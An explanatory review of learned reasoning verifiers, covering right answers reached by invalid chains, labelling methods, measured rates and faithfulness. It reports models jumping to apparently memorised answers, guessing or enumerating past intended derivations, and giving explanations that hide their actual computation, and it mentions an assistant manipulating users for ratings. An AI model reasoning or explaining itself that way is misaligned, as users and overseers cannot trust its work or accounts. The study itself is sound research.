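# Learned filters for faulty reasoning chains: can they catch right answers reached for wrong reasons?

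## What a reasoning filter is asked to do

Large language models tend to solve multi-step problems more often when they write out their working before they answer. This working is called a reasoning chain (also a rationale, or a chain of thought), and the model that writes it is the generator. A reasoning filter, or verifier, is a second model that reads the question and the chain, and accepts, rejects or scores the chain. Researchers train filters because generators make mistakes, and a mistake early in the working can make the answer wrong. Sometimes, though, a chain contains a mistake and still reaches the right answer.

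*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing filters on science and engineering problems, gives an example of a right answer reached by wrong reasoning. Asked to simplify 16/64, the chain cancels the 6 in the numerator with the 6 in the denominator and gets 1/4. The answer is correct, but cancelling digits is not a valid method. It would also turn 26/64 into 2/4, when the true value is 13/32. A program that only compares the final answer with an answer key will pass the solution, but a teacher who reads the working will not. Whether a filter should pass it depends on what the filter is for.

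### The parts of the system

Wu, Zhang and Zhao (2024), in *Mitigating Misleading Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Selective Filtering*, built a system, SelF-Reasoner, that is simple enough to show all the parts. A generator (they call it the reasoner) takes the question Q and writes a chain R. The filter reads Q and R together and outputs a verdict v, which is 1 for a chain it accepts and 0 for one it rejects. A third model, the answerer, then produces the final answer A:

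- if v = 1, A = Answerer(Q ∘ R), where ∘ means joining the two texts;
- if v = 0, A = Answerer(Q).

The first line is answer extraction, in which the answerer reads the final answer from the question and the chain. The second is a fallback, which is whatever a system does after a rejection. Here, the system answers without a chain.

One of their examples shows why a reasoning filter would be useful. A multiple-choice question asks what results from applying for a job, and the options include "praise" and "being employed". The generator's chain starts from the premise that people generally get praise when they are accepted for a job. This leads to the conclusion that applicants get praise, and the chain then rules out each of the other four options, including "being employed". The answerer therefore chooses "praise", although the system answers correctly without the chain.

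Other systems use the filter for best-of-N selection, in which the generator writes N solutions to the same question and the system keeps the one with the highest filter score. Neither kind of system has an answer key for a new question. The key is used earlier, in training, where the filter needs labelled examples. An answer label marks a chain valid whenever its final answer matches the key. A process label records whether the reasoning itself is valid, either step by step or as a whole. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes outcome labels as checking the endpoint and step labels as showing where the valid reasoning lies.

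### What makes a chain valid

A chain is valid when its steps are true and follow from the question and from one another. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) has a formal version. Take a problem P and a solution S with steps s₁ to sₙ, and write Hᵢ₋₁ for everything that comes before step sᵢ. Let V(sᵢ | P, Hᵢ₋₁) equal 1 if the step contains none of a fixed list of reasoning errors, and 0 if it contains at least one. Then

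Correctness(S | P) = V(s₁ | P, H₀) × V(s₂ | P, H₁) × … × V(sₙ | P, Hₙ₋₁).

The formula is a product, so a single zero makes the result zero. The cancelled 6s therefore fail under this definition, regardless of the final answer.

The requirement that steps follow from the question is easy to overlook. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a chain that multiplies 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the problem doesn't call for, and makes no other error. A filter that checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong, because every equation holds. A chain can also use suitable operations but include a false statement. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a chain that works out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice on each outing. The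 chain correctly finds 6 masks a day, states that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies by 2 and gets the right answer, 12.

### Four cases, two aims

A reasoning chain can be valid or invalid, and its answer can be right or wrong, which makes four cases. How the filter should handle each case depends on whether it is meant to protect the final answer from a misleading chain or to certify that the reasoning is sound.

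| Chain | Answer | If the aim is to protect the answer | If the aim is to certify the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Right | Accept | Accept |
| Invalid | Wrong | Reject | Reject |
| Valid | Wrong | Accept, and repair the fault elsewhere | Accept |
| Invalid | Right | Accept | Reject |

True steps that follow from the question should lead to a true answer, so when a chain in the third row really is valid, the error comes in after the chain ends. The answerer may misread the chain, the answer key may be wrong, or the checking program may fail to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected format. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) documents this last weakness in rule-based checkers, and *Generative Verifiers* (2024) also warns that answer checkers mark some correct solutions wrong.

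Real failures are not always easy to sort into this row. In one task from Wu and colleagues, the model must join the last letters of several words, so "bahrain, joyce, calibration, ambien" should give "nenn". Their system extracted "nern", and their table of examples lists this as an extraction error. But the chain was invalid, because it had replaced "calibration" with "calendar", and the answerer copied the chain's letters exactly. The same entry marks the direct answer, "nenn", as incorrect, because the reference answer printed beside it belongs to a different question.

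When a valid chain's answer is scored wrong because the extractor or the answer key is faulty, both aims call for accepting the chain, but a label based on the answer marks it invalid. Rejecting the chain might still lead to a correct answer if the fallback happened to do better, but it wouldn't fix the extractor or the key.

The two aims conflict in the last row, where faulty reasoning reaches the right answer. Someone who only wants the value of 16/64 already has it, so rejecting the chain doesn't help them and sends the question to a fallback that may get it wrong. Someone who wants to learn how to simplify fractions needs the filter to reject the chain, because its method fails on almost every other fraction. The preprint of *PRIME* (2026) has a similar case, in which a model calculates the area of a circle of radius 2 with the formula for the circumference, 2πr. It gets 4π, which is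 correct, but the formula would give the wrong area at nearly any other radius. The PRIME team had experts label separately whether each solution's final answer matches the reference and whether sound reasoning leads to it.

Uesato and colleagues had already measured the aims separately. Their final-answer error is the share of problems on which the system gives a wrong answer. Their trace error is the share of solutions *with right answers* that contain at least one wrong step, so it measures only the disputed row. They chose trace error out of a concern for safety, because a simple check on the answer removes chains that end in wrong answers but lets through faulty chains that end in right ones. In their view, which measure matters depends on the use. If a program or a quick look can confirm an answer, final-answer error is close to a complete measure of performance. In teaching, the steps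 are part of what the pupil wants to learn, and a person who asks a factual question can hardly rely on the answer without seeing its sources.

The two aims agree in three of the four rows, and Uesato and colleagues partly accept that the distinction matters little in mathematics, because a wrong step there usually spoils the answer. They expect the aims to diverge more in other domains, and their example is an assistant that earns higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

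The distinction also affects what we can conclude from a filter's score. A filter that reproduced answer labels perfectly would accept the cancelled 6s every time and still score perfectly. Wu and colleagues trained their learned filter on answer labels, although they describe it as assessing whether the chain has the right logical relation to the question. They acknowledge that judging whether a chain is correct, beyond whether it leads to the correct answer, "remains a complex task".

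### Valid and faithful

A chain is faithful if it actually produced the answer. A chain can be faithful or valid without being both.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a valid chain that is not faithful, from an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. The researchers traced the model's internal activity as it added 36 and 59. They found features that do the addition and, alongside them, something like a lookup table, which holds the sum of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model produced an explanation using the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method is sound, but as an account of what the model did, it leaves out the lookup.

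The letter-joining task has an example of the opposite case. Given "departmental, dome, pressed, fascinating", Wu and colleagues' generator wrote "funny" in place of the fourth word and took its last letter, y. The answerer extracted "ledy" from this chain but gave the correct answer, "ledg", without it. The chain is invalid, and it very probably caused the wrong answer, because removing it changed the answer.

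Under the definitions in *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a chain with errors can be a truthful record of flawed reasoning, and a chain with every step correct can be a justification that the model wrote after settling on its answer. Faithfulness and validity are harder to separate in practice. Nobody can observe the model's real reasoning directly, so the annotators looked for outward signs of unfaithfulness, and a judge of validity would also mark down several of these signs, such as skipped steps and unexplained reversals.

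Some chains fail on both counts. Barez and colleagues describe one that computes the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12. It calculates the hypotenuse as 16, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides without mentioning the change. A careful reader can catch that contradiction in the text. The lookup table in the addition example doesn't appear in the text, and Barez and colleagues hold that only access to the model's internals will reveal such a shortcut. A filter that reads a question and a chain can therefore certify, at most, that the argument is good, not that the model used it.

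### A short history

Later work built on a design from OpenAI. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, a new collection of school mathematics problems. They labelled each solution by its final answer alone and trained a verifier to predict the label. At test time, the verifier ranked 100 new solutions and the system returned the top one. A year later, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used GSM8K to compare feedback on the outcome with feedback on the process. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved to harder competition problems and had people mark each step as positive, negative or neutral. They released about 800,000 of these labels and used them to train a filter that scores each step instead of the whole chain, which most papers call a process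 reward model. Most of these filters chose among rival solutions, but Wu and colleagues used theirs to decide whether to keep a single chain or discard it and answer directly. More recent work has gone beyond problems with an answer to look up. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), for example, trained a verifier to judge whole mathematical proofs.

### The trouble with "false positive"

This literature often uses the term "false positive", but in conflicting senses. Cobbe and colleagues, and later Lightman and colleagues, use it for a right answer with an invalid chain. The test is a comparison with the answer key, which the solution passes despite its faulty reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses the term the same way. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), the test is the filter itself, and false positives are solutions that a lenient verifier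 accepted although an important step was missing.

*When Verification Fails* (2026) instead treats the detection of an error as the positive result, so a false positive is a correct solution that the verifier wrongly rejects. The paper also counts as false positives what it calls lucky catches, where the verifier rejects a bad solution for an unrelated reason and so reaches the right verdict through faulty reasoning. *BioPRM* (2026), on biology laboratory protocols, also treats error as the positive class.

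The senses of "false positive" can conflict even within one paper. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines a false positive as a right answer reached by a flawed route, then measures how well various models detect them. When a model flags the cancelled 6s, the detection is a true positive in the usual terminology, but the solution it flags is a false positive under the paper's definition.

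It is simpler to name the error after what the filter did. A false acceptance is accepting a chain the filter should reject, and a false rejection is rejecting one it should accept. "Right answer with an invalid chain" then describes the solution, regardless of the filter's decision. Accepting such a solution is a false acceptance if the filter is meant to certify reasoning, but not if it is only meant to screen out wrong answers.

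## What counts as a faulty chain, and how often a right answer hides one

Anyone who labels real chains soon finds some that are hard to classify as valid or faulty. A chain may contain an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the answer, or rely on a true claim without proving it. Whether such chains count as faulty affects both what a filter learns to reject and how common right answers with invalid chains appear to be.

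### Two ways to sort faults

Wang and colleagues asked annotators to read solutions to competition problems step by step. A solution with the right answer counted as flawed if it contained any of four kinds of error. Their examples come from Llama, Meta's family of general models, and Qwen-Math, Alibaba's family of mathematics models.

- A jump in reasoning skips essential steps. Llama-3.1-70B answered a problem about pairs of subsets with seven headed steps, which describe deriving a formula, simplifying it and using it. None of the steps contains any working, but the final answer, 245, is correct.
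- A logical error can be a misapplied theorem, a contradiction or an unjustified assumption. One problem asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B assumed values for the polynomial at three points, got 17 and checked that this polynomial meets the condition. It never showed that no other polynomial does better.
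- A calculation error is a mistake in arithmetic or algebra. In one problem the answer is the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The same Qwen model put the sum at about 3.318, when it is about 3.847.
- A conceptual error misreads a theorem, a concept or the problem itself. Asked for the last digit of a tower of powers of 24 that is 24 levels high, the model worked with a much shorter tower. Both numbers end in 6.

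The annotators could ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer, but applying this rule takes judgement. Wang and colleagues present the solution in the third example as flawed, even though its wrong decimal made no difference because the whole-number part is 3 either way.

In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Qiuyang Mang and colleagues sorted faults by how a faulty chain can still reach the right answer. They trained a small Qwen model by rewarding only right answers, then collected four of its solutions to each of 170 competition problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of fault types. Four annotators with advanced training in mathematics then checked the solutions and refined the list to six.

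| Kind of fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x isn't 0 (it isn't) | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Gets a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 for both | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is | 21 |
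| Miracle step | Solves its own equation to get x = −827, then writes the correct x = 73 | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that gives the largest area | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Gets x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

The last kind covers the harmless slips that Wang and colleagues' annotators could ignore. Two solutions that Mang and colleagues print for the same problem show why the choice matters. In the problem, each round reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. The point is at (−7, −1) after six rounds, and the solver must find where it started. One round takes (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y), so two rounds bring any point back to where it was. So do six rounds, which means the point started at (−7, −1).

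The first solution undid the moves one at a time but counted each move as a whole round, so it went back two rounds instead of six. Its answer was right only because two and six are both even. The second solution found the two-round rule and drew the right conclusion from it, but then wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) in an unnecessary final check. Mang and colleagues count both solutions as faulty, but an annotator following Wang and colleagues' rule could pass the second.

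### How the definition moves the rate

Leaving out harmless slips would remove at most 15 of the 131 faults in the table, or 11%. The effect can be much larger for other generators. In a larger sample, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 after Mang and colleagues retrained their model with a reward for sound reasoning, but harmless slips rose from 67 to 118. They attribute the rise to more detailed solutions, which leave more room for small mistakes. A single total for all faults would therefore understate how much the reasoning had improved.

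*Reasoning Jury* (2026) has a similar result for a newer model. A panel of models looked for defects in solutions by nemotron-3-super to problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. In solutions with right answers, the panel found an average of 0.99 defects, of which 0.17 were fatal. This means at most 17% of these solutions had a fatal defect, and fewer if some had more than one. The share of faulty solutions could be several times higher if every defect counts.

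Missing justification is more common than harmless slips in Mang and colleagues' data. Neglected preconditions, overgeneralisations and unverified assumptions make up 73 of the 131 faults, and in the examples of all three, the unproved claim turns out to be true. Many of these wouldn't count as faults under the definition in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), which calls a chain faulty if some step commits to a false claim about the problem, the relevant science or the chain's own earlier reasoning. A plausible claim without a proof doesn't count as an error, and neither does trying an approach and dropping it.

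Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, look at the method instead. They call a solution hacked if it reaches the right answer by search, enumeration or guessing at a point where the problem is meant to test a derivation. In one example, a model must find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It takes the sixth root, about 200,162, tests nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplies runs of six primes until one gives the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it avoids the number theory that the problem was written to test. The chain is still valid, since a whole number has only one prime factorisation and the match proves that the answer is right. Their rate therefore measures something somewhat different from the others.

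### Rates in question answering

Two studies of question answering got nearly opposite results. Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, tested Llama-2 7B, a small model from Meta, on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that each require several facts. The model gave the right answer in 59% of its solutions. GPT-4, given the relevant facts, judged only 19% of those solutions to have a valid chain. One rejected chain gives a Supreme Court justice's term as nine months, states that this is longer than a senator's six years, and correctly concludes that justices serve longer.

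The instructions to GPT-4 were strict. It had to reject any claim that the listed facts did not directly support, even if the claim was true, and to prefer "False" when in doubt. This may have lowered the 19% somewhat, but probably not by much. When people read 100 of the rejected StrategyQA chains, they found no error in only 3. Logical errors alone accounted for 46, factual errors alone for 15, and both together for 31. (The sample may have included chains with wrong answers, which are more likely to contain errors.)

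Wu and colleagues checked chains on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions on school science. People judged the reasoning correct in 94% of right-answer chains from the mid-sized generator and 96% from the largest. Each figure comes from a sample of 50, so they differ by one chain. With a sample that small, 94% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 84% to 98%, which is still far above 19%.

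### Rates in mathematics

The most detailed figures for mathematics come from Mang and colleagues' human labels. Annotators checked 859 solutions with right answers, from both the original model and the retrained one, and judged the reasoning faulty in 304 (35%). The rate was lowest on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, at 14% (44 of 316). It was 41% (29 of 71) on AIME problems, 45% (107 of 236) on problems from the AMC, an easier American competition, and 53% (124 of 236) on OlympiadBench.

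Other studies also find higher rates on harder problems. For *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues randomly sampled right-answer solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B from four benchmarks and had people check the steps. Errors became more common from the grade-school problems of GSM8K to the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH. Wang and colleagues saw the same trend with a model ten times larger. They also found that a larger model can reason less soundly than a smaller one. On AIME problems, the 70-billion-parameter Llama had a higher rate than a Qwen-Math model with 1.5 billion parameters, and its solutions had more jumps and logical errors.

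Some published rates are much higher, partly because the standard is different. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues of 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. When the final answer was right, the whole solution was correct 12.5% of the time for OpenAI's o1, 14.3% for o3-mini, and never for three other models. The models only occasionally reached right answers, so these percentages are probably based on few solutions.

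*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that 50% to 69% of right answers from three small models had flawed reasoning, defined as a reasoning score below 0.8. The average on GSM8K was 55%, four times the rate that Mang and colleagues' annotators found on the harder MATH problems. The two studies also used different generators. The 2026 rates depend on the cut-off, so they can't be read as counts of invalid chains.

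### Newer and stronger models

Mang and colleagues also tested four leading models of 2025 on a challenge set of 32 questions. Annotators found faulty reasoning behind 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates are not typical, because the team chose questions that its small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but only through faulty reasoning. The figure for o4-mini may also be too high, since its solutions were so terse that the annotators had trouble judging them.

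Some of the faults in the challenge set were omissions. When solving an equation in two unknowns, GPT-5 ignored the case where a denominator is zero. On a geometry problem, all four models overlooked that four points could lie on a line in different orders.

Yeadon and colleagues tested three 2026 models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. They first corrected the official answers to 14 of them. Each model attempted every question once, and 154 of the 237 solutions reached the right answer. Of those 154, 24 (16%) contained a false step, which is a substantial rate given that the definition ignores missing proofs.

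Ren and colleagues report that between 8.2% and 44.1% of right answers from frontier models were hacked, including 11.0% for Kimi K3 and 21.0% for GPT-5.5. The rate rose with difficulty, from 2.2% on common problems to 28.3% on olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. A panel of models made these judgements. On 300 solutions that experts also checked, the panel caught only 61% of the hacks the experts found, so Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds.

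That conclusion is doubtful. The panel flagged 32.4% of the 300 solutions, close to the experts' 35.2%, but judging from the published figures, about a third of its flags fell on solutions the experts had passed. These wrong flags nearly cancelled out the hacks the panel missed in this sample, which the team had deliberately stocked with suspicious solutions. For a model that takes fewer shortcuts, wrong flags could outnumber missed hacks, making the reported rate too high.

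### Guessing and difficulty

The share of right answers with invalid chains depends on how often the generator reasons badly and on how often bad reasoning still leads to the right answer. Let v be the share of chains that are valid, and assume that these all end in the right answer. Let g be the chance that an invalid chain ends in the right answer too. The share is then

(1 − v)g / [v + (1 − v)g].

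For Llama-2 on StrategyQA, v, the share of chains that are valid, is 0.59 × 0.19, or about 0.11. Right answers with invalid chains made up 48% of all solutions, so g, the share of invalid chains that end in the right answer, is 0.48 / 0.89, or about 0.54. That is only slightly better than chance, as one would expect on yes/no questions. For Wu and colleagues' mid-sized generator, which got 79% of ScienceQA right, v is about 0.75 and g about 0.19. Invalid chains were rarer and less likely to end in the right answer. The answerer in this system takes its answer from the chain, so a chain that supports the wrong option usually produces a wrong answer.

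Harder problems lower v, which raises the share even if g stays the same. Ren and colleagues found that weaker models were more likely to take shortcuts on problems they couldn't solve, and that shortcuts were especially common on problems with short, easily checked answers. They also told models to avoid shortcuts and to abstain if they had no valid derivation. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the strongest version of this instruction reduced accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%, and right answers without a hack fell from 41.2% to 35.2%. Just over half of the lost accuracy therefore came from hacked solutions, but the models also gave fewer properly derived answers.

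Mang and colleagues found invalid chains behind 41% of right answers on AIME problems. Blind guessing can't explain that rate, because each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. With a g of 0.001, even a model whose chains were valid only 10% of the time would have invalid chains behind fewer than 1% of its right answers. Some of the invalid chains were probably close to a valid solution, with a missing condition or a harmless slip. Miracle steps need another explanation, because the correct value appears without any working that leads to it.

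### Recalled answers

Mang and colleagues suspected that the model was recalling the answer. To test this, they made it answer without writing a chain and listed its top 64 candidates using beam search, a method for finding a model's most probable outputs. The list included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME problems, 64 random guesses would include it about 6% of the time. The right answer was on the list for 83% of problems with miracle steps, against 63% of problems with other faults.

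Mang and colleagues concluded that the model had probably memorised some answers in its original training. When a derivation failed, it could then jump to the remembered answer. They also considered several other explanations. The problems were not easy, since the model solved fewer than 20% of them at the first attempt even when it wrote a chain. The answers were not easy to guess either, because OlympiadBench answers include expressions such as 2^1009, and the right one was on the list about as often there as on the other benchmarks.

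The evidence for this is only correlational, as the paper acknowledges. Problems with miracle steps may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, their answers may be easier to approximate, which could put the right answer on the list without any memorisation. An answer's presence among 64 candidates also doesn't mean the model would have picked it. The sample is small too. If the 83% comes from the 21 miracle steps in the table, the gap of 20 percentage points amounts to about four cases. A stronger test would change the numbers in each problem, so that a memorised answer was no longer right, and see whether miracle steps became rarer.

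### How far judges agree

Judges can apply the same definition and still disagree. Kawabata and Sugawara labelled 100 chains themselves, compared their labels with GPT-4's, and report a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and equals (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each judge had assigned labels at random in the same proportions. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so 0.62 is fairly good but still leaves a considerable number of chains in dispute. Gemini labelled 45% of Mang and colleagues' 859 solutions faulty, whereas people labelled 35% faulty.

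Human experts also disagree, especially about where a chain goes wrong. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators independently read the same 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the chain contained an error. They agreed on the first faulty step only 43% of the time, or 64% allowing for a difference of one step. In their discussions, the annotators disagreed most about how to treat approaches that a model tries and then abandons.

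In the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, and two models labelled all 237 after a debate. For 79% of the solutions that both labelled, the physicists and the models agreed on whether there was an error. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. Those decisions account for 16 of the 24 right answers found to have faulty chains. Without those 16, the rate would fall from 16% to 5%, although the lead author may also have cleared some chains that one side had marked as faulty.

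## Labelling chains as valid or invalid

A filter needs thousands of labelled chains, and experts work slowly and often disagree. Most training labels therefore come from sources that take less effort. The easiest to use is the answer key, which contains no information about the reasoning. Having people read every step takes the most effort, along with using formal tools where a program can check the steps.

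### The answer key

Write y = 1 for a chain whose final answer matches the key and y = 0 for any other. Training adjusts the filter's score p, a number between 0 and 1, to make this loss as small as possible over N chains:

L = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)].

The loss is lowest when p equals the probability that the answer is right, given the question and the chain. The formula doesn't include the chain's validity, so a right answer with an invalid chain is a positive example, and a low score for it increases the loss.

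At the rates Kawabata and Sugawara found on StrategyQA, about 590 of 1,000 solutions would get positive labels, and about 478 of those 590 would have invalid chains. About four in five positive labels would therefore be wrong as judgements of the reasoning.

Answer labels can also mark a valid chain invalid when the answerer misreads it or the checking program fails. In the circle example from *PRIME*, a rule-based checker rejected a right answer because it didn't recognise "4pi" as "4π". That chain was invalid, but the checker would have rejected a valid one for the same reason.

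### Training on better and worse positives

Kawabata and Sugawara tested whether these wrong labels harm the filter. They built three training sets of the same size. The negatives were always solutions with wrong answers, and only the positives differed:

- In the low-quality set, the positives were solutions with wrong answers, in which the researchers had replaced the final answer with the right one. Almost none contained sound reasoning.
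- The baseline set used ordinary answer labels, so any solution with a right answer was a positive.
- In the high-quality set, the positives were right answers whose chains GPT-4 had judged valid. GPT-4 checked up to 20 solutions to each question, and the researchers dropped the question if none passed.

Each filter then chose among five candidate solutions to a question. One had a right answer and a valid chain, two had right answers and invalid chains, and two had wrong answers and invalid chains. Rationale accuracy is how often the filter chose the valid chain, and answer accuracy is how often it chose a right answer. Random choice would score 20% on the first and 60% on the second.

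The filter trained on low-quality positives found the valid chain about as often as chance, while the one trained on high-quality positives did much better than the baseline. As the researchers replaced the baseline positives with high-quality ones, 10% at a time, rationale accuracy rose but answer accuracy hardly changed. Better labels mainly affected which solutions the filter preferred among those with right answers.

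The baseline filter's rationale accuracy on StrategyQA was 30.13%, which is above chance but weak evidence that the filter had learned anything about reasoning. A filter that always picked a right answer and ignored the chain would score 33%, because one in three candidates with right answers has a valid chain. Baseline filters scored only slightly above 33% on DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic (36.02%), and ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions (38.90%).

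### Why answer labels worked better for arithmetic

Uesato and colleagues got a much more favourable result on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. They trained one step-scoring model on answer labels, which marked every step in a chain by whether the final answer was correct, and another on human judgements of the steps. The first model's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels it was trained to predict only 77% of the time.

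Early steps might account for part of this gap, because a sound first step gets a negative answer label if the chain later goes wrong, and no model could reliably predict that from the first step alone. But the results were similar when the researchers looked only at the last step.

The answer-trained model also helped to select sounder solutions. The paper's headline fall in reasoning errors among right-answer solutions, from 14.0% to 3.4%, compares two different systems. The 14.0% is for PaLM-540B, a Google model given a few worked examples in its prompt. The 3.4% is for DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and filtering.

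A fairer comparison keeps the generator the same. When a majority vote over 96 solutions chose the answer, 11.4% of the right-answer solutions contained a reasoning error. This fell to 4.4% when the filter trained on answer labels helped to choose, and to 3.5% with the filter trained on human step labels. Each figure comes from 200 solutions, so the gap between the two filters is about two solutions. The filters were also not fully independent, because the second started from the first one's parameters and so had been trained on answer labels too.

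Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising correct steps was easier for their model than working out the answer and checking it. A filter that could solve every problem would not need the chain, but a weaker filter needs other signs that the answer is right. Sound steps are a useful sign if faulty steps usually lead to wrong answers, which is more likely when the answer is a whole number than when it is yes or no.

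The fine-tuned GSM8K generator was right 59% of the time with a single solution per problem, the same as Llama-2 on StrategyQA. If 11.4% of the GSM8K generator's right answers had faulty reasoning, labelling by the answer key would give a positive label to about 67 invalid chains in every 1,000 solutions, compared with 478 on StrategyQA. An invalid chain would then reach the right answer 14% of the time on GSM8K, compared with the 54% calculated in the same way for StrategyQA in the previous section.

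On GSM8K, a filter that distinguishes valid chains from invalid ones but uses no other information would have a loss about 71% lower than a filter that gives every chain the same score. On StrategyQA, its loss would be only about 9% lower. Training on answer labels therefore rewards recognising sound reasoning strongly on GSM8K but weakly on StrategyQA. These numbers are rough because the 11.4% comes from solutions chosen by majority vote, but the difference is large enough to explain how both findings can hold.

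Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found a similar contrast. On competition mathematics, the models they tested rarely reached a right answer through invalid reasoning. But when asked which of two responses was better, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly, and a 7-billion-parameter model did so in 44%.

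Answer labels don't always work well in arithmetic, though. Uesato and colleagues also trained a generator by rewarding only right answers, without human-written solutions to imitate. After a majority vote, 19.8% of its right-answer solutions had reasoning errors, compared with 12.4% after filtering. The filter had learned from that generator's solutions, so more of its positive examples probably had invalid chains. The same problem should arise on competition problems, where right answers come from faulty chains more often than in school mathematics.

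### Completing the chain from each step

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used the answer key to label individual steps. A model called the completer takes the question and the chain up to a given step, then finishes the solution N times. The step's hard label is 1 if at least one completion reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise. Its soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer. If two completions out of eight are right, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.25.

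This requires no human labellers but a lot of computing. *Math-Shepherd* ran eight completions per step on about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. At that setting, a six-step chain needs up to 48 completions. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a later method, OmegaPRM, which reduces the computing by using binary search to find the first faulty step. The search repeatedly halves the part of the chain that could contain that step. It can stop there because a filter can be trained without labels for the steps after the first error.

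A completion label shows whether the completer can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) identifies two resulting errors. A faulty step can get a positive label because the completer corrects it, and a sound step can get a negative label because the completer makes a mistake afterwards.

Invalid chains that reach the right answer are especially likely to pass. In the face-mask chain from the first section, the step that wrongly counts 2 days in a day already reaches the right answer, 12. Almost any completion from there will repeat that answer, so the false step gets a positive label.

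With more completions, a sound step is less likely to fail, but a faulty one is more likely to pass. Suppose a completer reaches the right answer from a faulty step 10% of the time. The chance that the step gets a passing hard label is 1 − 0.9ᴺ, which is 34% for four completions and 57% for eight. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they checked *Math-Shepherd* labels against 160 GSM8K steps they had labelled by hand. Hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions but less accurate with more. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels, but filters trained on them were no better than those trained on hard labels.

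A stricter rule for hard labels doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that filters got worse as they required more of the eight completions to succeed before labelling a step correct. They recommend rejecting a step only if all eight completions fail. On hard problems, a stricter rule would presumably reject many sound steps that the completer couldn't build on.

### Asking a stronger model

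A strong language model can also judge each step directly, which makes it possible to reject a right answer with an invalid chain and to accept a valid chain whose answer was scored wrong. The judge's ability affects which chains it mislabels. *SCAN* (2025) describes the approach as distilling a large model's ability to detect errors into a smaller filter, so the filter is likely to miss the errors that the large model misses.

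Judges are more accurate when they have reference material to check against. Kawabata and Sugawara gave GPT-4 the supporting facts supplied with StrategyQA, and Wikipedia paragraphs for the science questions. In the experiments with critiques, Wang and colleagues tested judges on 49 examples that the researchers had labelled themselves. GPT-5 mini was right on 49% when it judged the critiques directly, and on 86% when it measured how closely their main points matched a critique written by a person. With the same change, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 73% to 92%. The sample is small, but the gains suggest that good automatic labels may still depend on reference material produced by people.

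### Letting the generator compare its own chains

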